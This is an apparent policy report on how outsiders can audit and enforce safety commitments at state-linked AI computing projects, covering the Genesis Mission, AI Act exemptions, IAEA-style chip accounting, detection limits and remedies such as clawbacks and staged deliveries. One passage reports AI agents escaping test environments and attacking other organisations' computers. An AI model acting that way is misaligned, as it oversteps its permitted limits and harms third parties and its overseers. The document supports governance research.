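| Case | Who chooses the work | If the instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Public research cluster | Mostly researchers, who apply for time | The work would go on |
| State-linked company training a commercial model | Managers and customers, unless an official steps in | Most of the work would go on |
| Classified defence project | A ministry or its laboratory | The work would stop |

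The Dutch supercomputer that EuroHPC JU will own belongs in the first row. Public ownership lets officials direct a machine, but they aren't directing it if they let scientists choose the projects.

G42 is a harder case, because the UAE's national security adviser controls it and it trains models of its own. If it trained a chatbot to sell to banks, the banks' needs would shape the work. If an intelligence service then ordered a special version, the training run for that version would be state-directed, even if it used the same chips and engineers. An auditor could ask for the contract behind each large run. Since a powerful official can give instructions without writing them down, the auditor should also find out who paid, whether they paid a normal price, and who received the weights.

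A machine can also move from one category to another. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on American nuclear weapons, installed Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. In its first year, scientists used it to study materials, disease and the electricity grid. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, where it ran OpenAI's o3 model for research on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. The laboratory had always planned the move, so nobody broke a promise. But an auditor who could have examined the machine before the move would have needed a security clearance afterwards. A funder should ask at the outset whether a machine may change networks. If it may, the contract could require a final chip count and a hash of all the logs on the day of the move.

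### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 as a national effort to use AI in science. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of a platform of supercomputers and cloud systems that can train large models. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership". The Secretary had to propose at least 20 national challenges and must update the list every year to reflect the administration's priorities. Participating agencies must use the platform to work on those challenges.

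The government sets the aims, though the research teams probably choose many of their own methods. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The Genesis Mission has also moved closer to defence. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that its list of challenges grew from 26 in February to 33 in July, and that the Pentagon expected to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration will use AI in one of the new challenges to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. In another, the Department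 of Veterans Affairs will use health records and genetic data to train models that detect disease early. Civilian auditors might well be able to examine the medical work but not the weapons work, so it makes more sense to ask whether each workload is open to audit than whether the whole mission is.

The order's security requirements are fairly demanding. The department must follow classification rules and federal cybersecurity standards, and vet outside users. But LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the order doesn't refer to any new or existing regulations, so an auditor would first have to find out which standards the department had chosen.

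The order requires very little on model safety. The Secretary must report to the president every year on six subjects, including the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships with companies. The list includes neither security incidents nor tests for dangerous capabilities, although biotechnology is one of the mission's priority areas. The first report was due by 24 November 2026, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a university would need some other law to sue over careless handling of its data by the platform.

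### What shuts auditors out

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. A developer that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act, because the system's use is not exclusively military. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so a public research cluster could train a very capable model outside the Act's rules.

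This matters for the gigafactories, which the EU wants to be capable of both civilian and military work. If the firm with 10,000 chips set aside 2,000 H100s for a defence ministry, those exempt chips could do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in about five months, at 40% of peak 16-bit speed. The contract could cap the exempt share and require a separate electricity meter for it. Outsiders would then know how much computing was exempt, even if they learned nothing else about it.

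The rules may still apply to classified work, but the auditor can't see the evidence. Classification now extends to private companies. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to let AI systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX into its classified networks. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a further plan for companies to train copies of their models on military secrets in accredited data centres. Only company staff with clearances would get access. Because a model can sometimes repeat what it learned in training, the government would probably treat the new weights as secret too. Outside testers could then examine the ordinary version of a model but not the version trained on secrets, which may be more dangerous.

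EU member states can also invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A state hosting a gigafactory that the EU helped to fund could cite the article to refuse information to the Commission's auditors.

A foreign funder also has to deal with sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not judge another state's official acts. Courts in many countries make an exception for commercial activity. A state-owned company that sold computing time and then refused a promised inspection might therefore have to defend itself in a foreign court, but a defence ministry training a secret model probably wouldn't. The funder can ask for a written waiver of immunity before it pays.

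Even with a waiver, a foreign judge can't force a state to let inspectors into a site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sorted ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the suspected state's approval. Satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers do not, although a state can make some of them much harder to use. The other two methods, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, depend on hardware manufacturers.

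### Checks a state can place on itself

A government can give security clearances to inspectors who don't report to the project's managers. They would read the secret evidence and publish an answer to a narrow question, such as whether the laboratory has tested every model above an agreed size for its ability to help with biological weapons. The public would learn only "yes" or "no", so it would have to trust the inspectors.

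Large American departments already have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can examine much of their departments' secret work, but their independence is in dispute. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* that many House Democrats voted against an anti-fraud bill in June 2026 because they feared it would give his administration more influence over the remaining inspectors general. A watchdog whom the president can remove is a weak check on a project that the president launched, so a national audit office that answers to the legislature would be a better employer for inspectors with security clearances.

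Legislators can also oversee state projects through their control of public money. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. A committee could make next year's money depend on a classified report about model tests and security incidents, since a budget cut alone isn't an audit.

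This power has limits. Congress doesn't vote on the $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help that companies have pledged, which is more than five times the figure in the Senate draft. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the donors. Lawmakers also depend on what officials tell them and when. MeriTalk reports that in July the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies less than an hour before the House science committee questioned the president's science adviser. That left members little time to prepare questions about the commitments.

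Insiders may be the only people who notice that a secret project has broken its own rules. Wasil and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels, legal support and rewards. They cite a 2016 case in which three people exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers were awarded $83 million. In a state-directed project, however, the government would have to reward people for exposing the government itself, and an engineer who took classified files to a newspaper could go to prison. A lawful channel therefore has to lead to someone with a clearance and no stake in the project, such as a legislative committee's own staff.

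A determined government could also stop employees from making contact. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. If inspectors interview everyone on a team, managers can't tell from the appointment list who complained.

### The argument that states cannot be audited

A government can weaken all of these checks when they become inconvenient. Sceptics go further and doubt that anyone outside can audit a state at all:

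1. A state controls who enters its territory, so inspectors see only what it lets them see.
2. It can hide the facilities that it doesn't want them to see.
3. No court can compel it to open them.
4. Therefore, an audit of a state can only confirm what the state has chosen to reveal.

The premises are at least as true of nuclear programmes as of data centres. Yet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, have visited nuclear sites since the 1960s, and some of their findings were very unwelcome to the governments concerned.

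### Why states let nuclear inspectors in

Governments consent in advance because they get something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections, known as safeguards, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours aren't building bombs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which only states that accept international oversight could import the most advanced chips. He notes that the first nuclear safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that governments accepted more intrusive inspections later.

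Inspectors can also do their job without seeing a state's secrets. Many states have signed an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access but lets the host limit what inspectors see through "managed access". The host may cover a control panel or switch off a screen, for example, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there. Similarly, inspectors at a data centre might count the racks in a defence hall without seeing the screens.

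Nuclear safeguards are a weak precedent for auditing the United States and China, the leading states in AI. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. A closer model for a classified cluster is New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Each opened some of its most sensitive bases because it wanted to see the other's. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which supports the sceptics' view that access lasts only as long as the inspected state consents. But withdrawing consent alerts other states, and they can plan for the worst.

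### Judging a state as a whole

In the 1980s, Iraq passed routine inspections of its declared nuclear sites while secretly working to make material for a bomb. Inspectors learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The case showed that inspectors can check every declared site correctly and still miss a secret programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded by assessing each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

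Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how IAEA analysts compare three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and everything else, including news, trade data and what other states pass on. Roughly once a year, the analysts draw a conclusion about the state. A database gathers public material twice a day and tags it by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Each analyst is responsible for certain countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries.

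For nuclear material, the comparison starts with a simple balance, which would work for chips too:

> Chips at the last count + arrivals − recorded departures − chips present now = chips unaccounted for

Suppose a state declared 40,000 chips last year. Exporters' records show that 12,000 more have arrived since, and the state has papers for 3,000 that it scrapped or sold abroad. It should therefore have 49,000 chips, but inspectors find only 44,000 at the declared sites. The missing 5,000 might be in a warehouse, or the papers might be wrong, but the inspectors can now ask the state to account for a specific number of chips. They could find this gap without knowing where to look because the record of arrivals came from exporters the state doesn't control.

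Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public database for AI quite soon, because they wouldn't need any government's consent. She considers compulsory hardware inventories much less feasible, because no international body has the power to require them. In a state-funded project, the funder can require an inventory by contract, so this obstacle applies mainly to projects that a state pays for by itself.

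For a state that has only a standard agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It can say the same of *all* nuclear material only for states that also have the Additional Protocol. An auditor of AI projects should be just as explicit about whether a report's conclusion covers only what was declared or everything.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

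| | Nuclear material | Chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of controlled dual-use equipment | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of production |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's figure for decades | Falls as developers find more efficient methods |
| Physical traces | Particles that laboratories can detect years later | Heat and power use while running, but no trace of what the chips computed |
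| Copying | Impossible | Anyone with access can copy the weights |
| Signs of purpose | Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium | The same chip serves medicine and weapons design |

Belfield's figures on supply point to an advantage in auditing AI, because a state that wants a secret cluster has to get its chips from a handful of companies, at least for now. Most of the other differences help a state conceal a project.

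Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, a long industrial process that inspectors can monitor. This is his reply to critics of an "IAEA for AI", who often object that software is intangible. He accepts that this is true of the finished model, but not of its training. The comparison works for the most advanced models, but it doesn't help once a model exists, because a government could receive the weights on a disk and never need a large cluster to train them.

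### What outsiders can find

The chip balance shows that something is missing but not where it is. The best public figures on finding it are in a paper from July 2026 by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who draw on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry:

| What researchers have established | Chips | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
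| Chips in identified facilities | About 3 million | 15% |
| Chips traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Other chips, attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other chips, with small or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

Outsiders might find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images. The second figure is more encouraging, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or who uses it. A cloud company, for example, could rent its chips to a ministry. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the remaining chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Most of those may well be in ordinary offices and laboratories, but a million chips could fill 13 clusters of 75,000.

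Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but the evidence for that threshold is thin. They acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, in which a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

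Smaller sites are harder to detect mainly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on most buildings of that size. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips, drawing a tenth of a megawatt, fit into a 12-metre container with no outward sign that they are inside.

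The number of places to check also grows when investigators look for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would raise about 13 false alarms among 1,325 data centres and 300 among 30,000. At the smaller size, investigators relying on electricity records would have to rule out millions of ordinary commercial customers as well.

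Small sites can do work that matters. A thousand H100s would need about ten months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and a machine of Venado's size would need about four. Neither could compete with the leading developers, whose clusters are far larger. Satellites are therefore good at finding a state racing for the lead but poor at finding one repeating what the leaders did a few years earlier. As training becomes more efficient, more of the dangerous work will be possible at sites too small for satellites to find.

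These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. The second premise of the sceptics' argument is therefore true for small sites but doubtful for very large ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten have more confidence in tracking new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. If this tracking worked perfectly, investigators would need to search only for chips already in circulation. But they considered only whether the methods are technically feasible, and a government's refusal to cooperate may stop a tracking scheme long before it reaches any technical limit.

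### Findings without a court

No court can force a state to open a building. In 1992, IAEA laboratories found that samples from North Korea didn't match the country's declarations about its plutonium. The agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The inspectors failed to stop the bomb, but they showed that the declaration was false, against the state's wishes. The sceptics' conclusion therefore does not hold as a general claim, though it does hold in a narrower form. When a government runs secret software on known chips in a known building, outsiders have little evidence beyond the electricity use and whatever insiders are willing to tell them.

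An agreement can at least keep a state from benefiting by ignoring inspectors' requests for access. It could require inspectors who don't get access within, say, 30 days of asking to name the site and report that they were unable to verify the commitment. The state could still refuse access, but it could no longer claim to have passed the audit.

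## Enforcing a commitment after a breach

When an auditor reports that a site broke its commitments, or that inspectors could not get in, nothing changes until somebody acts on the report. Enforcement is a sequence of five steps:

1. **Detect:** somebody notices that the facts don't match the commitment.
2. **Attribute:** investigators establish who was responsible.
3. **Decide:** a body with the authority to do so rules that there was a breach.
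4. **Impose:** that body applies a penalty that the responsible party feels.
5. **Correct:** the party ends the breach and repairs the damage as far as possible.

The sequence can easily fail when several countries' laws apply. Suppose the firm with 10,000 chips is in the Gulf and its chips are American. A European public fund has bought some of its computing time, on condition that no tenant starts a large training run without a safety framework. A company registered in Singapore then trains a large model on the firm's chips without such a framework.

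| Step | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The auditor compares power readings with job records and finds 5,000 chips busy on an unlisted run | Local law forbids the operator to send customer records abroad |
| Attribute | The auditor traces the account to the company and finds out whether the operator knew | The operator blames a reseller, and the company's real owners are hard to identify |
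| Decide | The fund rules that the run broke the contract | American officials see no breach of export rules and take no interest |
| Impose | The fund withholds its next payment | A private tenant's money covers the gap |
| Correct | The operator closes the account, and the company tests the model | The company has already copied the weights to another country |

A contract can prevent some of these failures. It can require the operator to get every customer's consent to share records with the auditor, and it can make the operator pay for any tenant's breach, even if the operator didn't know about it. Then the fund would not need to prove who knew what. An honest operator might have to pay for a tenant's lie, but it could claim the money back from the tenant, whose identity it was supposed to check.

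### Who can use which remedy

| Remedy | Who can use it | When it is strongest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a payment | Funder | While large sums are still due | The site may have other income |
| Withholding a delivery | Exporter or supplier state | Before the last chips arrive | The chips already on site keep working |
| Recovering a subsidy | Grant-giver | Soon after payment | The recipient may have spent the money |
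| Ending a purchase contract | Customer | When the operator depends on that customer | The customer loses its computing time and usually its audit rights |
| Revoking a licence | Supplier state | While the buyer still needs one | An exempt buyer has no licence to lose |
| Fine | Regulator | When the company has sales or assets in the regulator's territory | The legal maximum may be less than the gain |
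| Ban on future exports | Supplier state | While the company has no other supplier | The supplier's own companies lose sales |
| Arbitration | Parties to the contract | When the contract fixes the damages beforehand | It is slow, and outsiders can't start it |

Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, is useful mainly in cross-border disputes. More than 170 countries, including the UAE, have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. A European funder might therefore collect on an award in Abu Dhabi more easily than on a judgment from a Belgian court. But the funder would struggle to prove that it had lost money because a tenant didn't test a model, especially if the model had harmed nobody. The contract should therefore set in advance the sum payable for a breach, such as a fixed amount for each day the operator keeps inspectors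 out.

### How large the loss has to be

A simple model, which owes much to the economist Gary Becker, treats a breach as a gamble. The threat of punishment deters a party when:

> probability of detection and punishment × loss if punished > gain from the breach

If the gain is 100 and the probability is 0.3, the loss has to exceed 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333.

The probability covers more than the auditor's work. Suppose auditors detect 75% of breaches and trace 80% of those to the right party, and officials then punish half of the cases they receive:

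> 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3

Perfect detection would raise the probability of punishment to only 0.4, and the loss would still have to exceed 250 to deter a breach. If officials instead punished every case that auditors had traced, the probability would rise to 0.6 and any loss above 167 would be enough. With these invented figures, a funder would gain more from getting officials to punish consistently than from improving detection.

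Delay also weakens a penalty. A company that discounts future money by 10% a year treats a fine of 537 due in five years as equal to a fine of 333 today.

The model assumes that the party keeps its gain. If it had to return the 100, a further penalty of just over 233 would be enough. A company can return money, but nobody can be sure it has deleted every copy of an AI model's weights. The model also works badly for governments that consider an AI system vital to their survival, because they may value the gain more highly than any penalty a contract could impose.

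### Taking back a subsidy

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, has two clawback provisions, which let the government take the money back. Ropes & Gray's *CHIPS Act Proposed Rule Would Impose Significant China-Related Restrictions on Fund Recipients* (2023) describes both. Under the "Expansion Clawback", a recipient agrees not to significantly expand its chipmaking capacity in China or another "foreign country of concern" for ten years from the date of the award. The "Technology Clawback" applies to a recipient that knowingly does joint research with, or licenses technology to, a "foreign entity of concern" in a sensitive field.

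A recipient can lose the full award under either clawback. After a technology breach, the Commerce Department "shall recover the full amount", according to award terms from NIST, the departmental agency that runs the programme. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2023), an expansion breach "may result in" full recovery, which seems to leave officials more choice.

The expansion limit is a fairly good example of a checkable commitment because it has a named party, a fixed period and a stated consequence, and a new factory is hard to hide. The technology limit is harder to enforce because officials must have told the company beforehand which technologies raised concern, and must then prove that it acted knowingly.

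Nobody appears to have used either clawback so far. The Commerce Department did take back $7.4 billion of CHIPS money from Natcast, a nonprofit that ran the national semiconductor research centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser*. But the department disputed whether Natcast was a lawful body, and had not accused it of breaching either limit. The case shows that a government can recover a large sum when it wants to, and it may also make companies worry about losing a subsidy for political reasons.

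A government may also give up such rights. When the United States became a large shareholder in Intel in August 2025, the company announced that clawback terms on $2.2 billion of grants it had already received would be removed. A government that penalizes a company it partly owns bears some of the cost.

A funder that copied the clawbacks for a data centre would have to deal with three problems:

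- **The ceiling.** If the grant was €200 million and the probability of punishment was 0.3, the expected loss would be €60 million. A breach worth more than that would pay, so the contract would need an additional penalty.
- **The missing money.** The operator will have spent the grant on chips. If they lose their value evenly over five years, selling €200 million worth after three years would raise about €80 million. A bank guarantee would be safer.
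- **Excessive penalties.** An official who can only take back everything will probably take back nothing when an inventory arrives two weeks late. A scale would be more credible, such as 2% of the grant for a late inventory, 25% for a refused inspection and all of it for diversion.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules for such models, giving misleading information, ignoring a request for corrective measures and refusing access to a model for evaluation.

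These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure:

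1. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and ask for corrective measures before it opens a formal case. It can ask for access to the model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it.
2. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures before opening a case, such as keeping the model off the market.
3. It opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings.
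4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on misleading information.
6. The provider can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time in court. The Commission then has another five years to collect the money.

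With a 0.3 probability of punishment, the expected cost of the largest possible fine is 0.9% of a year's turnover, or a little over three days of sales. A state laboratory with no sales, if the Act covered it at all, would face a fine of at most €15 million, with an expected cost of €4.5 million. Both figures look small beside the cost of a frontier model. Exclusion from the market could hurt a commercial developer more. If a company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, eight weeks of exclusion would reduce its revenue by about the amount of the maximum fine.

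For a gigafactory, the tenant that developed the model would pay the Article 101 fine. The consortium would pay only if it was also the model's provider, so the public buyers need their own penalties for the operator's conduct.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine under Article 101. It had sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

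In the most serious case, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October and planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

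The incidents were easy to detect because both companies disclosed them. The Commission may find it harder to establish that the law applied. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act covers only models already on the market. It also quotes a Commission official as saying that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, a developer could do dangerous work in a publicly funded data centre without breaking the Act, as long as it never released the model. A funder can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the contract that safety conditions apply from the first day of training.

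The Commission has separate powers over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalties among them. Periodic penalties grow until the company complies, so they suit a continuing breach, such as a refusal to let inspectors in. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to set the amount, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines.

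### Staged deliveries

A supplier state can keep some leverage by sending chips in batches and checking compliance before each one. Suppose an operator expects five batches, each worth 150 to it, and will lose any remaining batches if officials catch and punish it. The gain from a breach is again 100, and the probability of punishment is 0.3.

| Batches delivered | Value still to come | Expected loss from a breach | Enough to deter? |
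|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 180 | Yes |
| 2 | 450 | 135 | Yes |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | No |
| 4 | 150 | 45 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

In this example the threat stops working after the third batch, with two-fifths of the chips still undelivered. In practice it could fail sooner, because an operator with more chips can also gain more by misusing them.

The supplier could respond by inspecting more often as deliveries go on. After the fourth batch, the probability of punishment would have to exceed two-thirds, and after the fifth, no amount of inspection would deter a breach, because the operator would have no deliveries left to lose. The parties could therefore agree on a deposit, a little over 333 in this example, that a bank would hold until the commitments expired. A large deposit is expensive for an honest operator, though the operator could earn interest on it.

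New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* proposes something similar for the UAE. The number of suspected diversions would affect the size of future shipments, and regular intelligence assessments would give the Emirati authorities time to respond to American concerns. The institute also argues that extending the preliminary deal for 500,000 chips a year to 2030 would give Washington more leverage, which is consistent with the table above.

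The proposal counts *suspected* diversions, which may not have happened. If the evidence is secret, the UAE can't easily show that a missing chip is in a repair shop. The supplier could also cut deliveries over a commercial dispute and call it a security concern. A better rule would let the supplier delay a shipment on suspicion for a fixed period, say 60 days, but cancel it only after inspectors from both countries found that a diversion had occurred.

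### Does leverage end at delivery?

The strongest argument that a supplier keeps leverage over a buyer after delivering chips is that chips age. An operator that wants to attract frontier model developers has to buy new hardware every few years, and the US could refuse to sell it.

An export ban can hurt the company it targets. In April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American technology for seven years, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. However, ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts to make its products, whereas a data centre that received no more chips could keep running its existing ones for years.

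The site would still need repairs. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, more than half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. Many such faults need only a restart, but a site without spare parts would gradually lose capacity, although it could take parts from idle machines or buy them from smugglers. Withholding software updates would also work slowly, because the existing software would keep running. But that software would have a growing number of known security flaws, which could make it easier to steal the model weights that the commitment was meant to protect.

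Reputation matters most to an operator that sells to many customers. A bank might leave a cloud provider after inspectors reported that the provider had rented chips to a front company. The bank can't react to a confidential finding, so this pressure works only if the findings are published.

The UAE's alliance with the United States gives both sides leverage. In the Federal Register, BIS credits the UAE with a key role in advancing American interests during the war with Iran and puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Washington could threaten to withhold weapons over a breach by G42, but would risk a quarrel with a partner it needs. Just Security reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX recently increased its investment in a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral. It sees this as a sign that the UAE wants options outside the American and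 Chinese systems.

The July 2026 rule left the United States with some formal leverage as well. Most private Emirati companies still need chip licences, and many space products need separate permission from the State Department, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. BIS could also remove a company from its list of exempt buyers. It issued the July rule with immediate effect and without prior public comment, and could presumably reverse it the same way. Just Security, however, argues that the administration gave away control over computing power, one of the country's most valuable geopolitical assets.

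Leverage therefore continues after delivery if the operator plans to stay in business, but it mostly ends there if the operator wants to commit a single large breach. For example, a company that hopes to buy American chips in 2030 has a lot to lose by cheating in 2027, but a government that needs its cluster for six months to train one secret model may not care whether it ever gets another chip.

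### Return rights in nuclear agreements

US law requires nuclear cooperation agreements with countries without nuclear weapons to include a right to demand supplies back after delivery (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Washington can use this right if the buyer's government explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The right covers the material and equipment supplied and any plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer produced with them.

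The agreement with the UAE took effect in December 2009 and runs until December 2039. A president may exempt an agreement from the legal requirements, but Kerr and Nikitin report that no agreement in force relies on an exemption, so the Emirati agreement probably includes the right of return. The UAE also gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel (Hopf, 2012, *Congressional debate over terms of future 123 agreements*). It has therefore already accepted stricter terms than most buyers in exchange for sensitive American technology.

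A chip agreement could adapt several of these terms:

| Nuclear agreements and US law | Possible version for chips |
|---|---|
| Right of return after a nuclear explosion or the end of safeguards | Right of return after diversion, or after 30 days of refusing inspectors |
| Covers nuclear material made with the supplies | Covers models trained in breach of the agreement |
| Safeguards on the supplies never expire | Inspections continue until the operator scraps the chips |
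| Exports stop after a material violation of the agreement | The next delivery stops |

Under the nuclear rules, a material violation is enough to stop exports, but demanding the return of what was already exported requires a more serious breach. A chip agreement would benefit from remedies graded in the same way.

Chips are easier to return than a used reactor, which is huge and radioactive. G42's 35,000 approved chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, which workers could load onto cargo planes. But the buyer could keep a copy of any model it had trained. The supplier could demand that the buyer delete the weights, although no inspector could prove that it had deleted every copy.

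A return right also needs the cooperation of the government that broke the agreement, and a state that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to return its chips. The right would still have legal value, since it would settle who was entitled to the hardware and make it harder for the state to present a ban on new exports as unprovoked. A supplier that leased the chips would have a simpler claim because it would still own them. The parties should also agree beforehand whether a buyer that returns chips gets any refund.

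### Enforcers with reasons not to act

In June 2018, two months after banning exports to ZTE, the US Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban. President Trump had complained that too many jobs in China were being lost. ZTE had to pay $1 billion, set aside another $400 million, replace its directors and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS. The settlement was severe by most standards, but other companies also learned that their governments could bargain over an American export ban.

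The Commission has reasons to be cautious with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The gigafactories also depend on American chips. The Commission is preparing formal proceedings anyway, which suggests that these pressures have not been decisive, though imposing a fine would test its willingness to act more than opening an investigation.

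Commentators disagree about whether private interests affect American decisions on the UAE. Just Security's article speculates that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner "may also have helped" bring about the July rule, while BIS gives the close military and commercial partnership as its reason. The article also reports that the Commerce Department authorised earlier chip sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. If so, an official who found a breach at G42 would have to consider whether acting on it might endanger that investment.

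According to Kerr and Nikitin, US nuclear law lets the president waive an export cut-off by determining that the cut-off would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence and security. Congress then has 60 days of continuous session to overturn the waiver with a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to prevail. Congress has also acted on its own initiative, suspending nuclear cooperation with China by law after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Clinton didn't complete the steps to restart cooperation until 1998.

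Funders and supplier states can make inaction harder by changing what happens when no one makes a decision. If a payment goes out unless an official blocks it, a reluctant official can let it through by doing nothing. If it goes out only after an auditor has certified compliance, the same official has to sign a document to release the money. G42's chip exemption works the second way, because it lapses in April 2027 unless BIS gives notice.

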